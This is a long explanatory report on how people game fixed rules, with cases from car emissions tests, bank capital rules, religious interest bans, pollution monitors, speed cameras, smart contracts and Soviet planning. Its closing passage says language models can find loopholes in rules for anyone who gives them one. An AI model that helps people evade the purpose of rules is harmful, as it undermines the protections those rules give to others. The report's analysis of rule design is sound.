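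The EU planned to lower the assumed share of electric driving for plug-in hybrids on 29 November 2026. The day before, the European Commission proposed postponing the change until 2030 for those with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). The car and parts industries had asked for a freeze in March, in a letter to the Commission's president titled *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026). Member states and the European Parliament can still object. Asking for a freeze is lobbying, not gaming, but regulators who can amend a rule can also use that power to keep a known mistake in place.

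### Correcting the figures with road data

EU law adopted in 2019 required the Commission to work out, by 2026, whether it could use the meters to stop the gap from growing. Under such a scheme, it would adjust each maker's results from 2030 according to its cars' emissions on the road. Díaz and colleagues favour lowering a maker's future targets in proportion to the growth in its gap, and think this could start in 2027.

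In a simple version, suppose a maker has a target of 90 grams and a gap of 18 per cent in the starting year, so cars that meet the target emit about 106 grams on the road. If the gap grows to 21 per cent, cars that meet the same target emit about 109 grams. The mechanism would then lower the maker's target to 87.8 grams, which brings emissions on the road back to 106. The maker gains nothing from widening the gap, and officials don't need to know how it did so.

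This is promising for a fixed rule, because the formula could stay the same permanently while its inputs change. It would still allow whatever gap existed in the starting year. Dornoff and colleagues' proposal would also make up for excess emissions from before the correction began, which reduces the incentive to widen the gap before then.

Any correction would also make the meters part of the test. ICCT's *Coming back to reality* (2022) stresses that the meters must be accurate, and makers already have to demonstrate this when a model is approved. So far no fines depend on the readings, so makers have had little reason to distort them. Campbell trusted Chicago's census for a similar reason. Once fines depend on the meters, their past accuracy will be a poor guide to whether they can still be trusted. Even with accurate meters, makers would be held responsible for things they only partly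 control, such as how fast people drive and how often they charge.

### The 1988 bank capital rules

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money from shareholders and some long-term investors that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Shareholders often prefer the bank to have less capital, because the same profit is then a higher return on their money. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from mostly rich countries, agreed on a minimum. A bank had to multiply each loan by a risk weight, add up the results, and have capital worth at least 8 per cent of the total.

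| A loan of $10 million to | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| The government of a rich country | 0% | none |
| A bank in a rich country | 20% | $160,000 |
| Home buyers, secured on their homes | 50% | $400,000 |
| Any private company | 100% | $800,000 |

The weights ignored differences within each category. Suppose a cautious banker would set aside $300,000 against a loan to a very sound company and $1.2 million against a loan to a shaky one. The rule required $800,000 for both. The bank could therefore save capital by selling the sound loan and keeping the shaky one. If it did this across its whole business, its lending would become riskier while its official ratio stayed the same.

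David Jones (2000), an economist at the US Federal Reserve, described this and more elaborate techniques in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord*. Most relied on securitisation, in which a bank transfers loans to a separate company that pays for them by selling bonds to investors. Suppose a bank has $100 million of company loans and expects to lose at most $3 million on them. Under the US version of the rules in the 1990s, it could reduce its capital step by step.

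1. If it keeps the loans, it needs $8 million of capital.
2. If it sells them to the separate company but promises to cover the first $3 million of losses, it needs only $3 million, the most it can lose.
3. If the separate company makes the loans itself and the bank gives the same promise, the rules treat the promise as a guarantee to someone else. The bank then needs 8 per cent of $3 million, or $240,000.

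In each case the bank bears all the expected losses and the investors lose money only in a disaster, yet the bank's capital requirement falls by 97 per cent. The advantage of the third step depended entirely on which party was the lender on paper, and American regulators removed it in 2001.

Jones did not think all such arbitrage was harmful. Where the rule required far more capital than a loan's risk justified, securitisation kept lending to sound companies profitable. But banks could also use the same techniques where the rule required too little, and supervisors could not easily block one use without blocking the other.

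A Basel Committee working group led by Patricia Jackson (1999) found in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* that the average official capital ratio of major banks in the leading economies rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. The group also judged that arbitrage was already large and growing fast, especially at the biggest banks. Nobody could measure bank risk directly, as a fuel meter measures a car's fuel use, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was real or draw a curve like the one for cars. The bank evidence shows in detail how people gamed an unchanged rule, but it is much weaker on how quickly the damage grew.

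### When banks' own models set the weights

Supervisors tried to remove the incentive for arbitrage by bringing the weights closer to actual risk. A new agreement, Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, allowed large banks to estimate each borrower's chance of default with their own models if the supervisor approved the models. A formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. On its standard assumptions, a $10 million company loan with a 1 per cent chance of default in the next year required about $740,000 of capital. If the bank's model put the chance at 0.5 per cent, the loan required about $560,000.

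Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) studied the results in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using records of individual German loans. Supervisors had to approve each model, so banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. A bank could have some loans under its own models and others under standard weights at the same time, which made it possible to compare loans made in the same period.

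The models that banks used to calculate their capital underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and lost more money than loans made under standard weights, yet they carried significantly lower risk weights. The financial crisis, which began soon after the reform, may explain why defaults exceeded the forecasts, but it can't easily explain the difference between the two groups of loans, since both went through it.

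Banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their official estimates implied. A supervisor who sees only the model and its output will find it hard to tell whether a bank gamed the rule by picking the most favourable of several defensible models, or came closer to evasion by reporting an estimate it knew to be false.

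The 1988 weights were crude, but a bank could not lower the weight on a company loan by changing its opinion of the company. Behn, Haselmann and Vig conclude that simpler rules may work better. The large banks that could afford to build models got lower capital requirements and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that stayed with the standard weights.

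## Religious bans on interest as rules nobody could repeal

Governments eventually replaced the old car test and the 1988 bank weights, but they could not repeal the bans on interest in Jewish, Christian and Islamic law, because believers held that God had made them. These bans are the longest record of rules whose text people treated as unchangeable, and lenders found ways to earn a return under all three. But rabbis, theologians and Muslim jurists still had to decide what counted as interest, and they often designed or approved the workarounds themselves.

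### What the bans covered

In Deuteronomy, Israelites may charge foreigners interest but not one another. The verses on interest in Exodus and Leviticus seem to concern only loans to the poor, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, but Deuteronomy also covers business loans. The ban applies to both borrower and lender. *Contemporary Halakhic Problems*, a collection of essays on Jewish law, describes two reasons for it: people with money have a duty to help the needy with free loans, and a lender who takes no risk and does no work has not earned a profit.

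Christian theologians defined usury as any charge, however small, made simply for lending money (Storck, 2009, *Is Usury Still a Sin?*). They reasoned that borrowed money becomes the borrower's property, so anything he earns with it is his, and a lender who takes part of it is stealing (University of Toronto, *The Medieval Usury Doctrine*).

In the Quran, God permits trade and forbids *riba*, usually translated as usury or interest. A lender may recover only the sum he lent, so that neither side wrongs the other.

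All three religions let people profit from trade, from rent, and from investing in a business if they also share its losses. Most ways around the bans structure a loan as one of these arrangements.

### The heter iska

A heter iska is a Jewish contract that turns a loan into a business partnership. The Beth Din of America's *Shtar Iska Agreement* (2022), a form published by an American rabbinical court, works as follows for a sum of 100 at 5 per cent.

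1. An investor gives a merchant 100. Half is an interest-free loan, and the other half is a deposit that still belongs to the investor.
2. The merchant trades with the whole sum, and they agree to share profits and losses equally.
3. The investor pays the merchant one dollar for managing the deposit, because unpaid work for a lender would itself be a form of interest.
4. If the merchant claims a loss, he must prove it with two trustworthy witnesses. If he claims a small profit, he must confirm it with a solemn oath.
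5. He can avoid these requirements by paying the investor 5 a year and keeping any other profit.

The merchant is expected to choose the last option, so the investor gets 105 after a year. On paper, the extra 5 is the investor's half of an assumed profit of 10. If the business shrank to 80 and two witnesses proved it, the investor would receive only 90, the loan of 50 plus the 40 left of the deposit. Without witnesses or an oath, the merchant owes 105 whatever happened to the business.

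Rabbis developed these terms over several centuries. *Debt, Equity, and the Tricky Case of the Iska* (Rosensweig, 2026) describes an early method by Baruch ben Isaac, a medieval French scholar. The investor told the merchant to buy only very safe assets, expecting him to disobey. A merchant who broke his instructions had to cover any loss but still share any profit, so the investor's money was fairly safe, though he had no guaranteed return.

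In the fifteenth century, Israel Isserlin, a leading rabbi in the German-speaking lands, advised investors to accept only the testimony of the town's rabbi and cantor as proof of a loss, though these two would almost certainly know nothing about the business. He gave this advice even though he worried that such ingenuity would make the Torah look like a joke.

Mendel Avigdors of Cracow wrote the first standard heter iska in the sixteenth century. According to *Contemporary Halakhic Problems*, lenders who used his version earned no more if the merchant repaid late. Later rabbis fixed this with the half-loan, half-deposit form. They also added the oath, which worked because pious Jews avoided swearing even to true statements.

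Other rabbis tried to keep the partnership genuine. Some rejected Isserlin's choice of witnesses, since a merchant who could never prove a loss was simply a borrower. Moshe Feinstein, a prominent American rabbi of the twentieth century, wrote that a heter iska required both sides to understand the business, and that the business had to have a realistic chance of earning twice the agreed rate. If the most it could earn was 18 per cent, the investor could ask for no more than 9.

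### The triple contract

European merchants and their backers combined three contracts that the Church already allowed. In the first, a partnership, an investor might put 100 into a merchant's business and expect a profit of 12. In the second, the investor gives up 4 of the expected profit, and in return the merchant insures the 100 against loss. In the third, the investor sells the remaining uncertain profit of 8 for a certain 5. He then gets back 105 whatever happens, as he would from a loan at 5 per cent.

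The theologians had already approved partnerships and insurance. As Legal Cheek's *Meet the Fuggers and their lawyers who masterminded the deal structure* explains, they couldn't call a combination of the two usury without reversing their earlier decisions. The investor could therefore use approved contracts to get around the ban on interest.

The Fuggers, a German banking family, used the triple contract to raise money. After a scandal in 1509 over a cardinal's large investment with them, they spent heavily on theologians and other scholars who would defend the contract. The most prominent was Johann Eck, later famous as an opponent of Martin Luther. Pope Sixtus V condemned partnerships with guaranteed capital in 1586, but Leonard Lessius, a Jesuit who regularly talked to merchants at the Antwerp market, still defended the triple contract in a treatise of 1605. Decock's *In Defense of Commercial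 Capitalism* (2012) reports that many jurists, theologians and lawmakers opposed the contract, while Lessius argued that the authorities should encourage it because it put private savings to productive use.

### The prosbul

Rabbis also eased another biblical rule about debt. Deuteronomy requires creditors to cancel debts every seventh year. Someone who lent money in the sixth year could lose all of it, so people had good reason not to lend. Deuteronomy warns them not to refuse the poor for this reason.

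The Mishnah, the earliest major collection of rabbinic law, credits the solution to Hillel, who lived in Jerusalem in the first century BC. Before the seventh year, a lender signs a document called a prosbul. *Suftaja and the Laws of Interest in a Post Biblical Economy* describes this as a transfer of the debt to a court. The lender then collects the 100 on the court's behalf. The debt survives because the cancellation applies to debts between individuals.

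A leading rabbi had introduced the prosbul, so nobody had to trick a court into accepting it. It also served one purpose of the law but undermined another. Poor people could borrow again, but the seventh year no longer freed them from their debts.

### Telling good stratagems from bad ones

The rabbis called some loopholes *ha'arama* (cunning), a word they used for both resourcefulness and trickery. The Talmud scholar Elana Stein Hain studied these loopholes in a dissertation, *Rabbinic Legal Loopholes* (Stein, 2014), and then in a book, *Circumventing the Law*. In the dissertation she argues that the rabbis of late Roman Palestine spent less effort finding new loopholes than deciding which ones to close. They tended to accept a loophole if it protected someone from financial harm, or from breaking the law through no fault of their own, and to reject one that people used for profit or convenience.

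The rabbis closed one loophole, a double sale described in the Tosefta, an early companion to the Mishnah. Someone asks to borrow 100 zuz, a silver coin. The lender says he has no money but offers wheat worth 100 on credit, then buys it back for 96 in cash. The borrower leaves with 96 and owes 100. The rabbis conceded that this was not usury, since each step was a lawful transaction, but they banned it anyway as "cunning usury".

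In another case, a man who had given his property to the Temple wanted it back. He could divorce his wife, let her claim her marriage settlement from the property, and then marry her again. Rabbi Eliezer closed this gap without changing the biblical law by requiring any such man to vow at the divorce that his wife would never again benefit from him. Rabbi Joshua thought the vow unnecessary.

In *Circumventing the Law*, Stein Hain sorts loopholes into avoidance, which the rabbis permitted, evasion, which they prohibited, and "avoision", which they disputed. Fraade (2024), reviewing the book in *Elana Stein Hain, Circumventing the Law*, notes that the rabbis of the Jerusalem Talmud worried more than their predecessors that loopholes would weaken the law's authority. The heter iska fits Stein Hain's test awkwardly because investors used it for profit, but traders and craftsmen who needed capital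 would have struggled without something like it.

Muslim jurists had a similar debate about *hiyal*, or legal stratagems, and the double sale was again a central example. A lender sells cloth to a borrower for 105, payable in a year, and immediately buys it back for 100 in cash. Al-Shafi'i, who founded one of the four main Sunni schools of law, judged contracts by their outward form and accepted both sales if neither was a condition of the other. Maliki and Hanbali jurists gave more weight to the parties' intentions and rejected the arrangement as a disguised loan. Jurists of the fourth school, the Hanafis, wrote books of stratagems, but many Hanafis rejected this one too.

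### The dispute over tawarruq

Adding a third person makes the double sale harder to condemn. In *tawarruq*, someone who needs cash buys goods on credit for 105 and sells them to an unconnected buyer for 100. Most Hanbali jurists allowed this, but Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali scholar in early fourteenth-century Damascus, did not. He objected that it did the same harm as interest and also put the borrower to the trouble and expense of buying goods and selling them at a loss.

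Modern Islamic banks made tawarruq routine. A customer who wants 100 signs some forms, and the bank sells him metal for 105, payable in a year. He may never learn where the metal is. The bank, acting as his agent, then sells it for 100 and puts the cash in his account.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of scholars from many Muslim countries, allowed the older form of the practice in *Essence and Types of Tawaruq (Fiqh Compliant vs Bank Structured)* (2009). It prohibited the organised form, in which the financier arranges the resale, on the grounds that the parties collude in a trick to exchange cash now for a larger debt later. It also prohibited the reverse arrangement, in which the customer finances the bank. The sums can be identical in the permitted and prohibited forms, but a customer who finds his own buyer makes a real sale and takes the risk that the price will fall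 before he sells.

The ruling did not bind banks, and many kept offering organised tawarruq. A Shariah scholar who works with the industry defended the practice in Islamic Finance News' *Strengthen the practice, rather than prohibiting it*. He or she pointed out that another body of scholars had already issued much the same resolution without ending the debate.

Mahmoud El-Gamal, an economist at Rice University, made a broader criticism in *Islamic Finance: Law, Economics, and Practice* (2006). He calls much of the industry "Shari'a arbitrage", in which banks rebuild an ordinary financial product from medieval contracts and charge customers for the extra lawyers, scholars and trades. If the trades in the example cost 1, the customer receives 99 and still owes 105. El-Gamal thinks this attention to form neglects the ban's purposes, such as protecting people from excessive debt and unfair terms.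 He would prefer mutual institutions owned by their customers.

The criticism is strong where the customer ends up with the same debt at a higher price, but the contracts are not always identical to loans. Most scholars don't let an Islamic bank profit from late payment, so a debt of 105 stays at 105, and any penalty usually goes to charity. An ordinary loan of 100 at 5 per cent would grow to about 122 if the borrower paid nothing for four years. The ban still protects borrowers who fall behind from compound interest, even if it does little for those who pay on time.

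### Whether the bans were hollowed out

How much the workarounds weakened the bans depends on which of the bans' purposes is considered. A heter iska between merchants does not undermine the duty to give the poor interest-free loans, but it conflicts with the objection to earning money without risk unless the investor can really lose. In about 1900 Shalom Mordecai Schwadron, a rabbi in Galicia, allowed people to use a heter iska for purely personal loans, provided the borrower could escape the charge by swearing that he had made no profit. His ruling threatened both purposes, and Feinstein later took the opposite view.

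The Jewish ban on interest seems to have stayed in place while losing its effect. Investors first protected their capital, then secured a fixed return, and eventually lent at a profit to people who had no business to invest in. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Prohibition of Ribbit in the Modern World* finds many allowances for particular situations in earlier Jewish law, but none as general as today's heter iska. Nobody has figures on how much interest-free lending the ban produced in any period, so we can't tell from the legal texts how fast it weakened.

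The rabbis who interpreted the ban also wrote the contracts that avoided it and widened their use, and a leading rabbi introduced the prosbul. These are largely cases of enforcer drift, so they give little support to the argument that a fixed rule must fail even under a faithful enforcer. The triple contract is a mixed case, because merchants used it first and theologians approved it afterwards. The Fuggers' spending also shows that when nobody can amend a text, people lobby those who interpret it instead.

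Interpreters also closed loopholes that an enforcer who checked only the wording would have left open. Viewed one sale at a time, neither the Tosefta's double sale nor organised tawarruq broke the rule against interest on loans, so such an enforcer would have had to accept both from the start. The bans might then have lost their effect sooner, even without any drift in interpretation.

The best evidence for the argument comes from changes in the economy around the bans. Catholic theologians came to accept that a lender could claim compensation for profit he gave up by lending. Thomas Aquinas had rejected this claim in the thirteenth century, so the interpretation did change. But more people then became able to make the claim without any further change in doctrine. A medieval villager with nowhere to invest could seldom make it, whereas almost anyone who can buy shares or bonds can. This helps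 explain how Catholics can lend at interest every day even if, as Storck argues, the Church has never changed its teaching on usury.

The heter iska has had a similar problem with electronic trading. In *Spiro v. Fink*, a recent case before the Beth Din of America that Rosensweig analyses, one man gave another $500,000 under both a heter iska and an ordinary promissory note at 4 per cent. The money went into a brokerage account that lost more than three-quarters of its value in seven months. The recipient offered the bank's statements as proof, then offered to bring two bank employees to vouch for them. The judges agreed with him that the deal was an investment, but held that the contract required two witnesses, qualified under Jewish law, who had seen the losses happen. Computers had made the trades and nobody had watched them, so the recipient had to return the full $500,000 plus 4 per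 cent a year.

Rosensweig points out that a witness could once have watched a merchant buy a boat and seen it sink, but nobody can watch a share price fall in the same way. Rabbinical courts have nearly stopped administering oaths, so a recipient may also be unable to prove that he made no profit. If he can never prove a loss, he carries all the risk, and by the rabbis' own test the investment is a forbidden loan. The courts changed their practice on oaths, but the witness clause became almost impossible to satisfy because trading changed while the clause's wording stayed the same.

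## What automatic enforcement changes

The rabbis banned the double sale of wheat because they could see its purpose. The last premise of the argument against fixed rules is that a faithful enforcer can't ban conduct because of its purpose, and must accept any conduct that fits the wording. Machines now do much of the enforcement that officials used to do, so there is some evidence on what automatic enforcement changes.

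An official can take a bribe, favour a friend or get tired. Some householders escaped the window tax by bribing the assessor, which would not have worked on a machine that counted windows. But an official can also question a suspicious arrangement, such as a family keeping sacks of grain in its sitting room. A machine normally gives the same answer for the same facts, so people can learn its test exactly and know beforehand whether an arrangement will pass.

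Gaming a rule is more profitable when people can be certain that any arrangement that fits the wording will be accepted. Suppose an arrangement costs £1,000 to set up and saves £1,200 if the enforcer accepts it. If officials refuse one in three of these arrangements because they look like tricks, people who try it lose £200 on average, and few will bother. If a machine accepts everything that fits the wording, each of them gains £200.

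### Automatic air monitors in China

Local officials in China used to report how polluted their own cities were, though bad figures could keep them from being promoted. The central government began introducing automatic monitoring in 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the changeover to estimate how much pollution officials had been hiding.

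They made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after monitoring became automatic. Cities switched on different days, and there was no reason for the air to get worse on the day a city switched, so a sudden jump in the figures suggests that cities had been under-reporting pollution. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the new figures were right, a city with 135 micrograms of particles in each cubic metre of air had been reporting 100, and officials had been hiding about a quarter of the pollution.

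Greenstone and colleagues also found that under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, which is hard to explain just by new instruments giving higher readings than old ones. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the false figures had probably kept some of them from protecting themselves.

This is strong evidence that automation can stop evasion. The officials had reported false numbers rather than exploiting a gap in the wording of a rule, and the machines took over the reporting.

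### Pollution on days when nobody measures it

The American air monitors that Eric Zou studied had a different weakness, which was that anyone could predict when they would run. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for harmful pollutants and classifies each area by whether it meets them. Some monitors run every day, but others only once every three, six or twelve days on a predictable schedule, according to an EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) evaluation of whether such gaps lead to under-reporting.

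In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days in places where monitors ran once every six days. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The difference came from brief reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially during periods of high pollution, when a city was most likely to break the limit.

Satellites measure haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, not just the air people breathe in the street. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for haze to follow a six-day cycle, because traffic and factory shifts follow the seven-day week, and a six-day schedule falls on a different weekday each time.

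Local governments seem to have played a part, because cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. A warning may persuade people to drive less, but issuing it mainly when the monitor is on does more for the city's pollution record than for its residents' health. Industry may have played a part too. The American Economic Association reports that the counties with the largest gaps between monitored and unmonitored days tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining. This correlation doesn't show that any particular business timed its pollution to the monitoring schedule.

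Even when a machine enforces a test perfectly, people can game it if they know exactly when it takes place. Suppose a town's factories emit 100 units on an ordinary day and 70 on every sixth day, when an accurate monitor runs. The official average is 70, but the true average is 95. The factories have not falsified any readings, and they have not broken the law if it limits only what the monitor records.

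Local governments may also be able to decide whether a monitor runs. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, note that if regulators tolerate missing readings, local governments have a reason to skip monitoring when they expect bad air. They built a method to detect this by comparing gaps in the readings with the governments' own pollution alerts. If readings tend to go missing on days when a city has just issued an alert, breakdowns are unlikely to be the cause.

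### Speed cameras and average speed

Drivers game speed cameras in much the same way, except that they exploit the test's location. They slow down for the camera and speed up after it, which road safety researchers call a kangaroo jump. Speeding beyond the camera is still illegal, but the camera can't detect it.

Even so, cameras prevent crashes. *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps*, a meta-analysis of 63 estimates from 15 studies, found that cameras reduced crashes by about 20 per cent, with a smaller effect further from the camera. It found a 51 per cent reduction in fatal crashes, but that may be too high because authorities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many deaths. After an unusually bad year, deaths would probably have fallen anyway.

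Some countries have responded to kangaroo jumps by measuring average speed, which engineers call section control. One camera records a car as it enters a stretch of road, another records it as it leaves, and a computer divides the distance by the time. If the cameras are 10 kilometres apart and the limit is 100 kilometres an hour, a car must take at least six minutes. A driver who covers the first half at 130 has to cover the second half at about 81 or less to keep the average within the limit.

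A driver could do the whole stretch at 130 and then wait in a lay-by for nearly a minute and a half. He gains nothing from this loophole, because he reaches the second camera no earlier than if he had kept to the limit. People speed mainly to save time, and the cameras measure time, so the rule does not need an official to work out why the car stopped.

In the same meta-analysis, section control reduced crashes by 30 per cent, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone by 56 per cent. These figures come from only four studies. *Evaluation of the crash effects of section control* (Høye, 2014) examined 14 sites in Norway, allowing for general trends and changes in traffic. The number of people killed or severely injured between the cameras fell by 49 to 54 per cent, and the number of injury crashes by 12 to 22 per cent.

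Injury crashes fell by 46 per cent on the three kilometres beyond the second camera. Crashes should have become more common there if drivers had made up for lost time, so the result suggests that drivers who have slowed down for several minutes may not immediately speed up again. There were too few deaths and severe injuries on those stretches to draw a conclusion about them.

Section control, which measures a driver's average speed between two points, narrows a loophole by measuring more of what people do, as do the fuel meters that the EU now requires in cars. It works without an enforcer who understands the purpose of the speed limit. But somebody had to notice the "kangaroo jumps", where drivers brake for a camera and speed up after it, and change the test. The makers of a fixed rule would have to foresee such behavior and design the test to prevent it before seeing anyone do it.

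### The DAO and the rewritten ledger

Smart contracts come closer to fixed rules that enforce themselves than speed cameras do, because Parliament can change the law a camera enforces. A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out when certain conditions are met, without an official's approval. It is stored on a blockchain, a ledger with identical copies on many computers. Nobody can change the program after it is published unless its makers included a way to do so.

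The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund that worked this way on the Ethereum blockchain. In the spring of 2016, thousands of people put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. They would vote on which projects to support, and the fund's code would carry out their decisions. Under the fund's published terms, the code prevailed if it differed from any description of it in words.

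On 17 June 2016 someone used a flaw in the program to move about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund and worth around $50 million, into an account that only they could eventually draw on. The program made every payment as its code required. In an open letter soon afterwards, someone claiming to be responsible said they had merely used a feature of the code and threatened to sue anyone who took the money back. Nobody has shown that the letter was genuine.

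The letter relied on an idea known in the industry as "code is law". DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes this as the theory that anything people do with blockchain software is permissible if it follows the logic of the code. It resembles the Duke of Westminster's defence but is stronger in one way, because the DAO's investors had accepted terms that put the code first, while taxpayers never agree to a tax law's wording. If the investors could later appeal to what they had really meant, someone would have to judge what that was, and they had joined a fund that was supposed to work without judges.

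The reply is that the investors accepted the code because they believed it did what the fund's makers had described, and none of them joined intending to give a stranger a third of the money. Agreeing to be bound by a text doesn't mean agreeing to all its unnoticed consequences, though the investors had plainly accepted some risk of error.

The DAO's code held the money for several weeks before anyone could withdraw it, which left time to argue about the transfer. On 20 July most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers switched to new software that moved the DAO's ether into another contract, from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused on principle and kept the old ledger, with the transfer intact, going as a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

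Nobody amended the DAO's rules on either ledger. The majority changed the record of who owned the money, which the rules depended on but did not include. So even when a rule's text can't be amended, its results can still be corrected if the people who run the system that enforces it agree. The premise that enforcers are faithful was true of the program, which immediately applied the rules as written, including the loophole, but false of the larger system that the program was part of.

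This remedy is hard to use. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, so an unusually large share of Ethereum's users had a reason to act, and the delay in the code left time to recover the money. Another blockchain, Gnosis Chain, has since made a similar change to recover $9 million after a hack, according to DL News. But each such rescue makes later contracts look less fixed, and gives people with enough influence over a network a way to escape bargains they regret.

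### What American courts have decided

Victims can also go to court, but prosecutors have had mixed results. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a lending platform run by smart contracts, after driving up the price of assets he had used as security. He called it a successful and legal trading strategy. A jury convicted him in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation, but in May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions.

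WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the judge ruled for Eisenberg on two grounds. He found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price, but that prosecutors had not shown that this happened in New York, where they brought the case. He acquitted Eisenberg outright of wire fraud, because that crime requires a false statement that matters to the victim. The platform had measured the value of the collateral itself, and it had no rule against manipulation or requiring borrowers to repay.

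Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. They argued that "borrow" implies repaying, and that the platform's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They also said that people controlled the program and had paused it in response to Eisenberg. If so, Mango Markets, like a bank's fraud filter, was automatic but not fixed.

Another judge in New York, Jessica Clarke, reached a similar decision on 16 November 2026. Prosecutors had accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of taking $25 million in 12 seconds from traders who used automated programs on Ethereum. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that after a three-week trial in 2025, the jury deliberated for three days and could not agree. Clarke acquitted the brothers because they had made no false statement to carry out their plan. Toon's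 *Code is Law* (2026) quotes her view that they "may have frustrated the spirit" of the software's design, but that this was not fraud.

She also noted that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against their conduct. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as saying she was not deciding whether their conduct was "right or moral", or broke some other law.

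A month earlier, a jury in the same city had taken about two hours to convict Jonathan Spalletta, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. In April 2021 he had used errors in the smart contracts of Uranium Finance, a currency exchange, to take about $1.4 million and then about $53.3 million. The exchange then shut down. Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears* reports that before the trial he argued he had done nothing malicious with the code. His lawyers later told the jury that he had not damaged the exchange. But the prosecution's evidence included a message, quoted by McClallen (2026) in *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist*, in which he wrote that he "did a crypto heist".

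The difference in charges may matter more than any difference in what the four men and their programs did. Prosecutors charged Spalletta with computer fraud and money laundering. Eisenberg and the brothers faced wire fraud charges, which failed for lack of a false statement. The law firm WeirFoulds stresses that the Eisenberg ruling held only that the evidence did not show a false statement, not that people may do whatever code permits.

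Someone who asks a human banker for a loan usually has to say something about himself, and if he lies he commits fraud. A machine that takes its own measurements may never require him to say anything, so he can manipulate it without lying, and laws against lying then don't protect the victims. Both judges gave weight to the absence of written rules, so a platform that published a clear ban on manipulation might have a better case, though only because a court could apply the ban when the program could not.

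### When the rule itself is oppressive

This report has so far treated gaming as a failure because most of the rules it discusses served a purpose worth protecting, but some rules don't. The Soviet Union required people to have a permit to live in Moscow, and refused it to most outsiders. Some people got round this by marrying a Muscovite on paper, and others bribed an official. A machine that checked marriage records would have stopped the bribes but accepted the paper marriages. Ending bribery would have been no benefit to someone who wanted to join her family in the city, and her best chance would have been a paper marriage, because the machine couldn't check her motives.

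Soviet factories offer better evidence on what gaming does to a regime, because scholars have studied them closely. Planners set each factory a target, and managers earned bonuses for reaching it. The American economist Joseph Berliner interviewed managers and engineers who had left the country, and described the managers' methods in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). Managers hid some of what their factories could produce so that planners would set easier targets. They met targets on paper by making whatever counted most towards them, which reduced quality and variety. They also used *blat*, or personal connections, to get scarce materials that official channels did not supply.

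Managers had a good reason to hide capacity. Suppose a factory could make 120 tons and had a target of 100. If the manager made 120, planners might demand 120 the next year, and one broken machine would then cost him his bonus. If he made 103, he would earn a bonus and keep some capacity in reserve. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained in 1959 that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured their output by weight.

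Soviet planners revised their targets constantly, so Soviet planning provides little evidence about whether fixed rules decay. But it is relevant to a disagreement about how gaming affects an oppressive system. One view is that gaming weakens the regime's control. People who get food, medicine or a school place through friends depend less on the state and get used to ignoring its rules. They also divert its resources, as when a shop manager sets aside state-owned meat for his friends.

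The opposite view is that gaming helps the regime survive. A factory that received no steel through the plan could send out an agent, called a *tolkach*, to find some, and without him it might have stopped work. Berliner found that local party officials and inspectors often ignored these methods, because they too would be in trouble if the factory missed its target. Citizens who could get shoes through a cousin also had less reason to demand an economy that produced enough shoes.

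Alena Ledeneva, a sociologist who interviewed Russians about *blat* in the 1990s, argues in *Russia's Economy of Favours* (1998) that it made up for the planned economy's failures and let ordinary life go on, but also undermined the principles on which that economy was supposed to run. This seems right, and the balance between help and harm probably depended on the kind of gaming. Finding steel for a factory by forbidden means still served the planners' aims, while a sham marriage that let someone live where the state had decided she should not did nothing for the state.

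Informal dealing was widespread in the Soviet Union for decades, and the system lasted until 1991, which is some evidence against the more hopeful view. But nobody can compare it with a planned economy in which people followed every rule, which might have collapsed sooner or forced its leaders to reform. Informal dealing also benefited people unequally, since a butcher or a ticket clerk had something to trade, while a pensioner with no useful friends had to queue.

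Automatic enforcement would have stopped much of this dealing, because *blat* depended on people willing to bend rules. A machine controlling the warehouse would not have released the steel to the factory's agent or the meat to the shop manager's friends. But it would still have counted heavy chandeliers towards the plan.

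## AI systems that search for loopholes

Soviet managers learned from experience which goods counted most towards the plan. Language models, AI systems that work with text, can now do some of the work of finding such loopholes for anyone who gives them a rule to read. This can help people game a rule, or help its makers find gaps before adopting it.

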